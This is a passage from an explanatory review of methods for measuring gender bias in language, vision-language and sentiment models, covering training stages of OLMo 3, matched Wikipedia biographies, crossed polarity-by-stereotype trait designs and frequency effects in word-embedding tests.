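| after reinforcement learning | +0.37 | +0.44 | −0.49 |

Every later version wrote less favourably about both genders than the base model did, but the decline was smaller for women, so the gaps grew. The sentiment gap was significantly larger than the base model's at all three stages, but the change in the regard gap was significant only after preference optimization.

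These figures weaken the conclusion that gender hardly matters beside occupation. The effects of the 15 jobs on sentiment span only 0.68, from −0.05 for mechanics to +0.63 for chefs. After supervised fine-tuning, the sentiment gap between women and men is three quarters of that span and larger than the effect of a university education. Gender affects sentiment only slightly in the base model but substantially in later versions. The comparison is rough because the regression estimates a single effect for each job, and for education, across all four versions. If those effects also grew with training, gender would matter less relative to them in the later versions than this comparison suggests.

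The base model wrote more varied stories about women than about men with the same profiles. After further training, stories about men became much more varied while those about women changed little, so the women's stories ended up more alike than the men's. Gadhia and colleagues associate this kind of sameness with stereotyped portrayals. Measured by sentiment alone, training would appear to have improved the treatment of women relative to men.

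Part of the difference between the base model and the later versions may come from the prompts. A base model can't follow instructions, so the researchers gave it a first-person description and the opening words of a story to continue, whereas they told the later versions to write a story. This doesn't affect comparisons among the three later versions, which all received the same instruction.

### When the model chooses the gender

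In the gender-assumed half of the study, a second program inferred the gender from each story. When the researchers tested it on the stories with a stated gender, it gave the correct gender for 90.5%, the opposite gender for 5.5% and no gender for 4.0%.

The model's choice of gender depended strongly on the job. Gadhia and colleagues report this effect as odds ratios relative to artists, and the ratio for nurses is 7.40. If half of the model's artists were women, the odds would be 1 for artists and 7.40 for nurses, so 7.40 / 8.40 = 88% of nurses would be women. The table uses the same assumption for other jobs and also shows each job's effect on regard in this half of the study.

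| Job | Odds ratio for a woman | Women, if half of artists are women | Effect on regard |
|---|---|---|---|
| secretary | 8.21 | 89% | +0.42 |
| nurse | 7.40 | 88% | +1.13 |
| teacher | 2.29 | 70% | +1.08 |
| professor | 0.63 | 39% | +1.14 |
| mechanic | 0.016 | 2% | −0.55 |
| carpenter | 0.006 | 1% | +0.05 |

The model made most nurses and teachers women and wrote about them with high regard, while it made nearly all mechanics men and wrote about them with low regard. Professors are an exception to this pattern, since the model made them women less often than artists but wrote about them as favourably as it did about nurses.

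Training also made the model choose women more often. Compared with the base model, the odds of choosing a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference optimization and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. For all but the most male-dominated jobs, the model chose women at a higher rate than their share of the United States workforce. This is the opposite of the male default in the translation tests. The fine-tuning data don't explain the shift toward women, because they contain only 7.7% more female words than male ones and mostly describe the selected jobs as held by men.

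Chen and colleagues tested the link between job and gender in ten other open models. In their causal diagram, the gender that a model predicts depends on both the job and the template. Because they put every job into every template, they can estimate the causal effect of the job by averaging over the templates:

P(gender | do(job)) ≈ (1/50) × Σ P(gender | job, template)

The sum runs over 50 templates, and "do(job)" means that the researcher sets the job whatever the template says.

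Their early trials show why every job needs the same templates. Models tended to continue with "he" when the person in the sentence did something, as in "gave me suggestions". If a test used active sentences mostly for engineers and passive ones mostly for nurses, part of the apparent effect of the job would come from grammar.

They chose 20 jobs in which women average 89% of workers and 20 in which men average 94%. Half of the templates ask directly for the worker's gender, and the others start a text that a pronoun would naturally continue. Averaging the published results over five base models and their five instruction-tuned versions gives these figures:

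| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| women's jobs, share "female", direct question | 70% | 82% |
| women's jobs, share "female", continued text | 62% | 78% |
| men's jobs, share "male", direct question | 89% | 92% |
| men's jobs, share "male", continued text | 89% | 84% |

The models associated men's jobs with men more strongly than women's jobs with women. Instruction tuning strengthened the link between women and women's jobs. For men's jobs, however, "female" fell from 10% to 2% of answers to direct questions and stayed at 6% or 7% in continued text. "Male" became less common in continued text mostly because answers such as "they" replaced it.

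OLMo 3 may also have changed unevenly across jobs. The regression behind its odds ratios assumes that each training stage multiplies the odds of a woman by the same amount in every job, so it can't show whether the increase was concentrated in certain jobs.

The results don't show which feature of a job changes the predicted gender. The women's list includes nurses, receptionists and childcare workers, while the men's list is mostly trades such as plumbing and roofing, so the lists differ in the kind of work and its setting as well as in who does it.

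### A gender gap made of nurses and mechanics

The OLMo 3 results show how large a gender gap the mix of jobs can create by itself. Suppose a model writes stories only about nurses and mechanics, with the regard effects from the gender-given half of the study, +0.86 and −0.95. It treats women and men in the same job identically, but 90% of the women and 10% of the men are nurses. The averages are

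women: 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × (−0.95) = 0.68

men: 0.1 × 0.86 + 0.9 × (−0.95) = −0.77

Gender has no effect in this example, but the gap is still about 1.45 standard deviations, seven times the gender gap that Gadhia and colleagues measured in the base model. The omitted-factor formula gives the same result when the difference between the jobs, 1.81, is multiplied by the difference in the shares of nurses, 0.8.

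A milder version of this would appear in the study's own stories. The mix of jobs alone would produce an estimated gap of about 0.4 in women's favour, based on the odds ratios for all 15 jobs and the regard effects from the half without a stated gender. The estimate is nearly the same whether the model makes half or three quarters of artists women. With the job held fixed, the gap in the base model was only 0.06 and not significant.

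That result doesn't establish that the model treats women and men equally when it chooses the gender itself. The confidence interval (−0.10 to 0.23) includes the 0.20 found when the prompt stated the gender. The program that inferred the genders also mislabelled some stories, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. The researchers found no significant difference between the two halves of the study in how training changed the regard gap.

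Training moved the sentiment gap towards women by about 0.4 standard deviations when the prompt stated the worker's gender, but towards men by 0.2 to 0.4 when the model chose it. Stating that a worker is a woman therefore seems to change how a trained model writes about her, beyond the effect of her being a woman in the story. A researcher who tested only one of these settings would reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

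### Matching Wikipedia biographies

Researchers can't assign jobs to the people in existing texts, so they can instead compare people who already have similar jobs. *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios* (Field, Park and colleagues, 2021) does this with 444,045 English Wikipedia articles about living people. Its method is meant to balance every characteristic that Wikipedia's editors record, including nationality and age, whereas Bolón Brun and Gullón Altés had balanced only occupation.

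The method uses the categories that editors attach to articles, such as "American short story writers". It matches each article about a cisgender woman with the article about a cisgender man that has the most similar categories. Rare categories count for more, because sharing "American short story writers" is better evidence that two people are similar than sharing "Living people".

The number of categories creates a difficulty. Counting shared categories favours men with long lists of them, but dividing by the length of the list favours men with very short ones. Field and colleagues use a compromise that divides by

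0.7 × 9.3 + 0.3 × number of categories

where 9.3 is the average number of categories per article. An article with 30 categories has its weights divided by 15.5 and an article with three by 7.4, a ratio of about two instead of ten. In trials on randomly chosen articles, where a good method should find no differences, this version performed best overall.

They discarded pairs with fewer than two categories in common, which left 64,828 of the 108,915 articles about women (60%). The results therefore describe women who have a reasonably close male counterpart on Wikipedia, and may not apply to other women.

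Matching changed which words best distinguished the articles:

| | Before matching | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| men | he, his, season, him, League, club | he, his, him, himself, wife, Men |
| women | her, she, women, actress, husband | her, she, women, husband, female |

Before matching, three of the top words for men came from sport. They reflected the large number of male athletes on Wikipedia and were little evidence of how editors write about men. After matching, they disappeared, as did "actress" from the women's list. Most of the remaining words just state a gender. "Husband" and "wife" are also weak evidence that editors discuss women's marriages more, since most married women have a husband and most married men have a wife.

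Field and colleagues found that articles about women were shorter than the matched articles about men, averaging 669 words against 792, and were available in fewer languages, 5.4 against 6.1. Earlier studies without matching had found that women's articles were longer. The reversal could come from the matching, from Field and colleagues' exclusion of very short articles and people who had died, or from editors' work on Wikipedia's coverage of women between the studies.

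Their results for race isolate the effect of matching better, because they compare the same collection of articles with and without it:

| Group | Average length | All comparison articles | Matched articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 902 words before matching, 943 after | 711 | 959 |
| Asian American | 738 words before matching, 792 after | 711 | 854 |

Matching discards some articles about African Americans and Asian Americans, so the average lengths for those groups change too. Without matching, articles about both groups are significantly longer than the comparison articles. With matching, the difference disappears for African Americans and reverses for Asian Americans. A researcher using the unmatched lengths would have wrongly concluded that Wikipedia covers Asian Americans more fully than comparable people.

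Matching on personal characteristics leaves other explanations open. Women's articles had fewer edits on average, 126 against 147, but they were also newer, at 111 months old against 129. Dividing edits by age gives about 1.14 edits per month for both. The women's articles may therefore have fewer edits only because they are newer, and the age difference could also explain part of the difference in length. Whether to adjust for age depends on the question, since bias may be the reason editors created the women's articles later.

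The categories are also imperfect controls. If editors record women's achievements in less detail, a woman may be matched with a less accomplished man, and the comparison will hide some of the difference in treatment. Field and colleagues saw no evidence of unequal categories, but their method takes the existing categories as given. They present their results as systematic differences for editors to investigate and don't claim that gender caused them.

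### Age, experience and stereotyped language

Some gender differences within a job have little to do with whether a text is favourable. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations in June 2024. They gave the applicants female and male names that were similar in popularity, familiarity, ethnicity and the age they suggest.

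For the same occupation, applicants with female names were on average 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience than those with male names. When the model was given no name and chose the applicant's gender itself, the women were still 1.3 years younger than the men. United States census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men, so the age gap in the résumés doesn't simply reflect the workforce.

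A sentiment score could easily miss this, because a résumé with eight years of experience can sound as positive as one with nine, even though an employer might prefer the one with nine. The researchers had the model score the résumés from 1 to 100 and found that it favoured older applicants, but only by about 0.04 points for each year of age. At that rate, the average age gap of 1.6 years changes the score by less than a tenth of a point. Age raised men's scores more than women's. Young women scored higher than young men, but older men scored highest of all, so an average over all ages would partly hide how differently the model treated women and men.

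Stereotyped wording can also differ by gender within the same job. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) had six models write 23,400 short texts, such as lesson plans and letters, in the voice of a worker in India. The prompts combined 50 occupations with different genders and personalities. A program measured whether each sentence was closer in meaning to a set of sentences built from male stereotypes or to a set built from female stereotypes, and the most extreme sentence determined the text's score.

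Stating that the worker was a man moved the language towards male stereotypes, and stating that the worker was a woman moved it towards female ones, but by less. Several personality traits had larger effects than gender. Prompts about Machiavellianism, psychopathy, agreeableness and honesty all moved the language towards male stereotypes. The results for agreeableness and honesty conflict with the researchers' summary that kinder traits weaken male-stereotyped language, although openness and emotionality did weaken it.

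The measure also mixes job and personality. The male stereotypes include both "engineer" and "decisive", and the female ones include both "caregiver" and "empathetic", so a text about engineering can score as masculine whatever the worker's personality. This effect cancels out when Kumar and colleagues compare women and men, because both genders have the same 50 occupations. But it can still affect the overall score, so their finding that the models lean towards male stereotypes by default may partly reflect which jobs and words they chose.

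## Is it a trait's polarity or its gender stereotype that drives the result?

In 2019 Google Translate wrote "she" more often for positive Korean words than for negative ones, but nobody had rated those words for gender association. The positive list may have contained more words that people use to describe women. Researchers need positive words stereotypically associated with men and negative words stereotypically associated with women to tell whether a system responds to a trait's polarity or to its gender stereotype.

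### Crossing polarity with gender association

A crossed design sorts trait words by both properties at once. Half the words are positive and half negative, and within each half some are typical of descriptions of women and others of descriptions of men. This gives four groups, for which three simple explanations make different predictions:

| Group | Example | If polarity decides | If the stereotype decides | If every trait leans to women |
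|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive, used of women | gentle | women | women | women |
| positive, used of men | brave | women | men | women |
| negative, used of women | hysterical | men | women | women |
| negative, used of men | brutal | men | men | women |

The polarity column assumes a system that favours women. One that favoured men would show the reverse.

Comparing "gentle" with "brutal" can't separate polarity from stereotype, because "gentle" is both positive and stereotypically female, and "brutal" is both negative and stereotypically male. If all the positive words on a list resemble "gentle" and all the negative ones resemble "brutal", the researcher will see a large difference but won't be able to tell which of the two caused it. Separating them requires words like "brave", which is positive but stereotypically male, and "hysterical", which is negative but stereotypically female.

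A system may also respond to both properties. Let PW be its average lean towards women for positive words used of women, PM for positive words used of men, and NW and NM for the two negative groups. Then

polarity effect = (PW + PM)/2 − (NW + NM)/2

stereotype effect = (PW + NW)/2 − (PM + NM)/2

Each effect averages over the other property, so it helps to report all four averages. For example, if the stereotype matters for praise but not for criticism, PW − PM will be large and NW − NM will be close to zero.

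### Photographs with no visible job

*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) applied this design to 22 open-source assistants that answer questions about images. The researchers showed them 5,000 photographs of adults, half labelled female and half male. The photographs came from four public collections, one of which supplied two sets, one cropped closely around the face and the other loosely.

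Since a hard hat or a nurse's uniform could affect the answers, the researchers tried to remove every photograph that showed a job. They asked another model, InternVL2-40B, whether a particular job was recognisable in each of 204,671 images, and dropped an image if the probability of "yes" was above 0.25. To check this filter, they put the same question to GPT-4V for 5,971 images. The two models gave the same answer for 90% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.72, a level researchers usually call substantial.

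Agreement would have been slightly higher with a threshold of about 0.36, but the researchers preferred to discard too many images rather than too few. The filter removed about half of one collection. In three of the five sets, the photographs of men were more likely to show a job, so without the filter some of the apparent effect of gender could have come from occupation.

The main test used ten positive and ten negative traits. On a scale from 0 to 1, human ratings of valence range from 0.867 ("humble") to 1.000 ("generous") for the positive traits and from 0.061 ("selfish") to 0.392 ("lazy") for the negative ones, so the two groups don't overlap.

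The researchers asked whether the person in each photograph had a given trait, and offered "yes", "no" and "unsure" as lettered options in varying order. "Unsure" is the sensible answer, because a photograph can't show whether someone is honest, but twelve of the assistants chose it in fewer than 15% of cases. The researchers measured bias by averaging the probability of the letter for "yes" separately over photographs of women and of men. This can show a difference between the two even if an assistant would answer "no" every time.

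The traits that leaned most to women were "friendly", "creative", "enthusiastic", "generous" and "passionate". Of the ten that leaned most to men, eight were negative, and the other two were "humble" and "wise". How positive or negative a word was within its group made no visible difference. "Moody", for example, is milder than most of the negative traits but was among those that leaned most to men.

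This result fits the polarity explanation, but people may use some of the negative words, such as "arrogant" and "stubborn", more often to describe men than women.

### Twenty-four adjectives in four groups

To separate the two explanations, the researchers repeated the test with 24 adjectives from the lists that Hoyle and colleagues had extracted from digitised books. They picked six for each of the four groups, preferred words with a strong gender difference that are still in use, and discarded words about appearance. They then identified the adjectives that the assistants consistently gave to women or to men. Sorting these by group gives the following table:

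| Group | Given to women | Given to men | No consistent lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive, used of women | pleasant, gentle, charming, romantic, chaste, virtuous | none | none |
| positive, used of men | courteous, brave | powerful | rational, responsible, adventurous |
| negative, used of women | none | sullen, weird, notorious, awful | hysterical, haughty |
| negative, used of men | none | brutal, dumb, unfaithful, rebellious, wicked | unjust |

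All eight adjectives given to women are positive, and nine of the ten given to men are negative. The four that lean most strongly toward men are "sullen", "weird", "notorious" and "awful". Writers use these four more often to describe women, so a system that followed the usage in the books would have given them to women.

The two middle rows contain the 12 words for which polarity and stereotype make opposite predictions. Six followed polarity, only "powerful" followed the stereotype, and five had no consistent lean.

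Both effects can be estimated roughly by scoring each word given to women as +1, each given to men as −1 and the rest as 0. The group averages, from the top row to the bottom, are 1.00, 0.17, −0.67 and −0.83. The polarity effect is 1.33 and the stereotype effect is 0.50. The stereotype effect comes mostly from the positive words, where the two groups differ by 0.83, compared with 0.17 for the negative words. These figures ignore how strongly each word leaned toward women or men, and with only six words per group, a single word can shift them noticeably.

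The assistants thus seem to attach criticism to men whether it usually describes men or women, but to attach praise to women more readily when women usually receive that kind of praise. The researchers reach much the same view. They write in one sentence of their appendix that the assistants associate positive adjectives with males, but this must be a slip, because the sentence refers to the eight adjectives given to women and their summary at the end of the appendix gives the correct direction.

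### What "powerful" suggests, and what the photographs may show

"Powerful" is the only positive adjective that the assistants consistently gave to men. It is also the only one of the 12 positive words that clearly places a person in a social rank, so the exception may be about status rather than character. The assistants also gave most of the 21 work skills to women but "lead" and "work under pressure" to men, which is consistent with this explanation. Both results fit the link between power and men that Jiang described. One adjective can't establish that status explains the exception, but a list with more words like "influential" or "authoritative" could test it.

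Warmth is another possible explanation. Most of the positive words given to women describe someone pleasant to be around, while "rational", "responsible" and "adventurous" didn't lean consistently towards either gender. "Brave" doesn't fit this explanation, and neither does "humble", which leaned towards men in the first test.

The evidence against the stereotype explanation is also weaker than it looks in the table. The gender labels come from how often writers used each word, and few people today would call "weird" or "awful" a stereotype of women. Almost everyone would recognise "hysterical" as one, but the assistants didn't consistently give it to men. A harder test of the polarity explanation would use negative words that people today rate as feminine.

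The photographs also aren't minimal pairs. The researchers wanted traits that nobody could read from a picture, but a smile can suggest "friendly" or "pleasant", and a frown can suggest "sullen", "moody" or "irritable". If the women in these collections smile more often than the men, an assistant could produce part of the pattern by responding to expression rather than gender. "Unfaithful" and "notorious" are harder to explain this way. The researchers filtered the photographs by occupation, and matching them by expression too would show how much expression matters.

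When asked about jobs, the same assistants instead followed the gender split in the labour market. Construction worker, labourer and carpenter leaned most to men, while hairdresser and nurse were among those leaning most to women. One exception was "cleaner", which leaned to men although 88% of American cleaners are women. Several LLaVA-1.5 and MobileVLM assistants had significant gender differences for under 40% of the jobs but over 60% of the traits. If a test mixed jobs and traits, the ranking of the assistants would therefore depend partly on the proportion of each.

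The researchers also tried to remove the bias by retraining one assistant, InternVL2-8B, to give "yes" and "no" equal probability. The share of jobs with a significant gender difference fell almost to zero, but the share of traits with one only halved. All 22 assistants date from 2023 and 2024, and the larger ones already chose "unsure" more often, so current models may give different results.

### Holding the emotion word fixed

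An older way to deal with polarity is to keep the emotion word the same and change the gender of the person in the sentence. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did this in 2018 with their Equity Evaluation Corpus. Seven of its eleven sentence templates contain an emotion word, such as "furious" or "ecstatic". The other four are neutral, such as "I saw [person] in the market". They gave the sentences to teams in a contest on detecting emotion in tweets, but didn't reveal what the sentences were for until the contest was over. Fifty teams returned 219 sets of predictions.

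Both sentences in a minimal pair contain the same emotion word, so the word's own effect on the score cancels out. This matters because three quarters of the words express anger, fear or sadness.

The table shows how many systems gave consistently higher scores to each gender:

| Score | Higher for women | Higher for men | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| anger | 21 | 13 | 12 |
| fear | 12 | 23 | 11 |
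| joy | 25 | 8 | 12 |
| sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| valence | 22 | 9 | 5 |

Polarity alone does not explain the direction of the results. If it did, systems that favoured women would score them higher on joy and valence and lower on anger, fear and sadness. The results for joy, valence and fear fit this pattern, but the result for anger is the opposite and sadness is almost even. Kiritchenko and Mohammad connect the results to stereotypes about particular emotions, for example that women are more emotional and that situations involving men are more frightening.

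They also ran a simple system that learned only from word counts in the contest's tweets. It tended to give men higher scores for anger, fear and sadness, and women higher scores for valence, which is close to what polarity predicts. The contest systems also used other dictionaries and training text, which may have changed the pattern.

Most differences were small. Among systems with a consistent lean, the average gap was at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the largest gap for a single pair was 0.34. Gaps tended to be larger in the neutral sentences, where the system had little else to respond to.

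Averaging over all the pairs can still hide interactions between word and gender. Kiritchenko and Mohammad partly checked for these by repeating the analysis with only the sentences that matched each score, such as anger sentences for the anger score. They report similar results, so the higher anger scores for women don't come from sentences about joy.

Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, extended the approach from single sentences to whole film reviews. They made a female and a male version of each of 25,000 reviews by changing all the gender words, then had 63 sentiment classifiers rate both versions. The ratings differed significantly for 57 classifiers, of which 41 rated the male versions higher and 16 the female ones, whereas most of the contest systems had given women higher valence.

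The classifiers came from seven public language models, each retrained in nine ways on the reviews. Removing or balancing gender words in the reviews had no considerable effect, so Jentzsch and Turan conclude that the bias came mainly from the public models. They averaged over favourable and unfavourable reviews, so we can't tell from their totals whether a classifier treats praise of women differently from criticism of them.

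### Politicians in seven languages

Another approach is to fix the occupation and have the model supply the traits. Stańczak, Ray Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying gender bias towards politicians in cross-lingual language models*, collected the names of about 250,000 politicians. They gave language models each name with a blank beside it and recorded the adjectives and verbs that the models ranked most likely. They then used a method that Hoyle and colleagues had developed for books to find the 100 adjectives most strongly associated with each gender.

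In English, the adjectives associated with men were more often negative. This agrees with the image assistants, but the agreement doesn't extend to most of the other languages. The preprint, *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021), includes a regression from which it is possible to estimate the shares for one model, multilingual BERT:

| Language | Negative, men | Negative, women | Positive, men | Positive, women |
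|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40% | 30% | 18% | 25% |
| Arabic | 31% | 33% | 40% | 35% |
| French | 33% | 39% | 32% | 31% |
| Hindi | 30% | 35% | 32% | 30% |
| Spanish | 28% | 29% | 48% | 41% |
| Russian | 29% | 30% | 24% | 28% |
| Chinese | 28% | 27% | 46% | 45% |

The French figure for positive words about women is based on the assumption that the preprint has a misplaced decimal point, because the printed number would make the share negative.

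The words associated with women are more favourable than those associated with men in English, but less favourable in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish. In Russian, women have slightly more positive and negative words than men, and in Chinese there is hardly any difference. So a link between women and positive words can't be a general property of language models, or even of this one model. The researchers used a different sentiment dictionary for each language, so comparing women and men within a language is safer than comparing languages.

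The English result also depends on doubtful labels. The ten adjectives that the method ranked as most male and negative include "american", "first" and "great". Stańczak and colleagues note that the words for men had only weak gender associations, so the list for men included more neutral words.

Praise for women and men differed more clearly in subject than in amount. In the English models, the positive adjectives most associated with women included "beautiful", "lovely" and "sweet", and those most associated with men included "bold", "independent" and "modest". In the other languages too, positive words for women were mostly about appearance. Here the stereotype affects which compliments a model produces, even in languages where men receive more of them.

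### A lean to women that vanishes with negative traits

A test with only positive traits can't distinguish a favourable view of women from a tendency to connect any trait with women. In *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025) tested seven masked language models, which predict hidden words in a sentence, on nine groups of traits from personality psychology.

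For a sentence such as "The lady is known for her empathy", they hid the words that reveal gender and measured how probable the model found "lady". They then hid "empathy" as well and measured again. The score is

association = log [ p(gender word, trait visible) / p(gender word, trait hidden) ]

Dividing by the second probability removes any preference the model has for "lady" or "gentleman" independently of the trait. The researchers subtracted the average for female words from the average for male words, so a negative result means a stronger association with women. Their statistical model accounted for differences between templates and between trait words, and gave more weight to sentences that the language model scored as more natural.

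With positive traits only, RoBERTa-large leaned toward women and BERT-large toward men, while the two ALBERT models barely leaned either way. Even for RoBERTa-large, gender explained at most 13% of the variation in scores.

The researchers then added an opposite for each of RoBERTa-large's positive traits and reversed the sign of the scores for these negative words. After the reversal, linking a negative trait with men counts in women's favour, just as linking a positive trait with women does. These are five of the nine groups:

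| Trait group | Positive traits only | Positive and negative traits |
|---|---|---|
| serenity | −1.00 | −0.08 |
| extroversion | −0.76 | −0.07 |
| resourcefulness | −0.75 | −0.40 |
| agreeableness | −0.70 | −0.01 |
| emotional stability | −0.17 | +0.19 |

The average over all nine groups changes from −0.60 to −0.07. A researcher who tested only the positive traits would have reported that the model associates being calm, outgoing and agreeable more strongly with women.

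Shrestha and colleagues attribute the change to the negative sentences, which got more weight because they were more natural to the model in most groups. But that can't be the whole explanation. If negative traits had leaned to men as strongly as positive traits leaned to women, their reversed scores would also have averaged −0.60, and changing the weights would not have changed the total. The negative traits must have leaned to men much less than that, or not at all, or even to women. RoBERTa-large therefore doesn't show the image assistants' pattern, in which criticism went to men. It may be closer to the last column of the crossed design, where every trait leans to women.

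The combined score can't show whether polarity or gender stereotype drives the result, because equal leans toward women on the positive and negative traits would cancel after the reversal. Separate averages for the two lists would show whether this happened.

The wording of the sentences also mattered. BERT-large leaned clearly toward men in sentences like "my mother is cautious", but showed no bias in sentences containing the word "personality". In a small additional test, Llama 3.1-8B, a more recent text generator, showed no significant difference between women and men.

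### Do chat models favour women?

Recent tests of chat models have looked more at favourable treatment than at lists of traits. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* covers 11,270 conflicts described on Reddit and varies the gender of the narrator and of the other person separately. When the narrator was a woman, the odds that a model blamed her were 9% to 52% lower, depending on the model. The other person's gender mattered more. When that person was a woman, the odds that the model blamed the narrator were 2.7 to 9.2 times as high.

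Many of the conflicts were between couples, where swapping one person's gender also changes whether the couple is same-sex. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without romantic relationships. The effect of the other person's gender shrank, but it still multiplied the odds by roughly two to four.

Ratings of the other person give some idea of whether the models were responding to polarity or stereotype. On a scale from 1 to 10, the models rated women 0.29 to 0.49 points more reasonable than men in the same conflict. Being reasonable is a favourable trait and hardly a stereotype of women. But the models also rated women as more vulnerable, more in need of protection and less in control of the situation, which matches an old stereotype and isn't clearly favourable. A sentiment score would capture the difference in reasonableness but probably miss the others.

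*From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) found a similar combination in models that process both images and text. Most of them used more positive sentences for female characters, but they portrayed male characters with greater psychological complexity.

The polarity of the test items can also change a bias score without changing which gender a model favours. In *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026), six models averaged 0.200 on positive gender stereotypes in English and 0.293 on negative ones, and every model scored higher on the negative items. According to the paper, a higher score means a stronger concentration, not greater agreement with negative stereotypes. The positive and negative items came from different Reddit posts, so they may differ in more than polarity.

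A crossed test of current chat models would need words rated for both valence and gender association. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025), which tests models that interpret images, provides a list of trait words with valence ratings from −2.80 for "racist" to 2.26 for "sincere". The list has no ratings of gender association, and it includes "educated" and "appealing", which would bring schooling and looks into the test. The Glasgow Norms rate thousands of English words on both properties, so a researcher could use them to fill the four groups, matching stereotypically masculine and feminine words closely in valence.

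## Which confounds survive a cleaned word list?

Even after researchers remove words for wealth, looks and status and match the rest on valence and gender association, the words still differ in other ways. For example, a list of favourable traits may be mostly about kindness, and some of its words may be far more common than others. Templates, answer formats and scoring tools can also change a gender score even when the words stay the same.

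### Warmth and assertiveness within one polarity

Traits of the same polarity can describe very different conduct. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) distinguishes agentic language (speaking assertively, influencing others, initiating tasks) from communal language (caring for others, giving help, sustaining relationships). Social psychologists use a similar pair, warmth and competence. *HumT DumT* (2025) defines warmth as including sociability and morality, and competence as ability or skill.

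Each polarity contains both kinds of trait:

| | How a person treats others | How confidently a person acts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | kind | decisive |
| Negative | cruel | timid |

Stereotypes of women as caring and hesitant link "kind" and "timid" with women. Stereotypes of men as forceful and harsh link "decisive" and "cruel" with men. Suppose a translator follows these stereotypes and ignores polarity. It chooses "she" for 60% of words like "kind" and "timid", and for 30% of words like "decisive" and "cruel". If 80% of the positive list resembles "kind" and 80% of the negative list resembles "cruel", the shares of "she" are

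positive list: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%

negative list: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 36%

The 18-point gap comes entirely from the content of the traits, although it looks like an effect of polarity. If each list were half about how a person treats others and half about confidence, both would score 45%. The gap is nearly as large as the 20 points between positive and negative Korean words in Google's results for sentences with *kyay*. Several items that Cho and colleagues kept, such as "kind", the phrase for good manners and the phrase for harsh speech, concern how a person treats others. Trait content could therefore explain part of Google's result.

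Sentiment tools can't detect this problem. When Wan and Chang used a sentiment classifier to tell agentic sentences from communal ones, it was right 52% of the time, close to guessing. Counting words from agentic and communal dictionaries did no better, at 47%. In one of their examples, the sentiment classifier labels two biographies "positive" even though they clearly differ in agency.

They therefore trained a classifier for agency. ChatGPT wrote agentic and communal versions of sentences from biographies, and two people checked the labels and identified ambiguous cases, which the researchers removed. The classifier labeled 92% of held-out sentences correctly. Its accuracy is probably lower on ordinary text, which contains ambiguous sentences and sentences that are neither agentic nor communal.

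Wan and Chang classified each sentence in biographies, professor reviews and reference letters by ChatGPT, Mistral and Llama 3 as agentic or communal. All three models tended to describe men in more agentic terms than women. In Mistral's reviews of White, Black and Asian professors, the percentage of agentic sentences minus the percentage of communal ones was 7 to 8 points higher for men than for women in each racial group. Because every sentence gets one of the two labels, that amounts to about four more agentic sentences per hundred for men. A sentiment score would probably miss this modest gap.

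Favourable words can differ by gender in other ways too. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) found that a RoBERTa language model was much more likely to predict *hermosa* ("beautiful") for feminine Spanish nouns and *racional* ("rational") for masculine ones. Screening out appearance words would remove *hermosa* but keep *racional*.

The remedy is to put equal numbers of words in all four cells of the table and report the result for each cell. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) presents a dataset of sentences labelled for warmth and competence, which could help with scoring longer texts. Some words are hard to sort, such as "responsible", which can be used to praise both concern for others and the ability to take charge.

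Telling a model to be fair is not a reliable substitute. When Wan and Chang added an instruction to avoid gender and racial bias in agency, the gaps in Mistral's reviews grew to between 15 and 23 points. In ChatGPT's reviews of White professors, a 6-point gap favouring men became a 17-point gap favouring women.

### Common words and rare words

How often a word occurs can affect its gender score, especially in tests based on word embeddings. The best known of these is the word embedding association test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017. It compares two sets of words for people, X and Y, with two sets of attribute words, A and B. For example, X could be male names, Y female names, A career words and B family words. The test first measures how much closer each name is to the career words than to the family words:

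s(name) = average similarity to A − average similarity to B

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two words' lists of numbers. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The test then compares the two sets of names:

association = average s over X − average s over Y

*Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* (Sabir and Sharma, 2025) gives this form. The original test also divides by the standard deviation of s, which makes results from different word sets easier to compare. A positive result means male names are closer to career words than female names are. To score a single word, researchers often just compare its similarity to words for women with its similarity to words for men, as Garg and colleagues did with job titles.

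Similarities between word embeddings should reflect the contexts in which words appear, but they also reflect how frequent the words are. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) measured how far words leaned male or female in embeddings trained on the English Wikipedia with two methods, GloVe and skip-gram. Frequent words leaned male with both methods, and rare words leaned female with GloVe.

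Frequent words might lean male because they really do appear in more masculine contexts. To test this, the researchers randomly shuffled all the words in Wikipedia five times and trained new embeddings on each version. Shuffling kept each word's frequency but destroyed its context, so no word could have a meaningful gender association. Frequent words still leaned male.

This is probably because embeddings place frequent words near one another, and "he" appears 11.8 million times in this version of Wikipedia, compared with 3.5 million for "she". A common word such as "new" can therefore end up closer to "he" than to "she", whatever its context.

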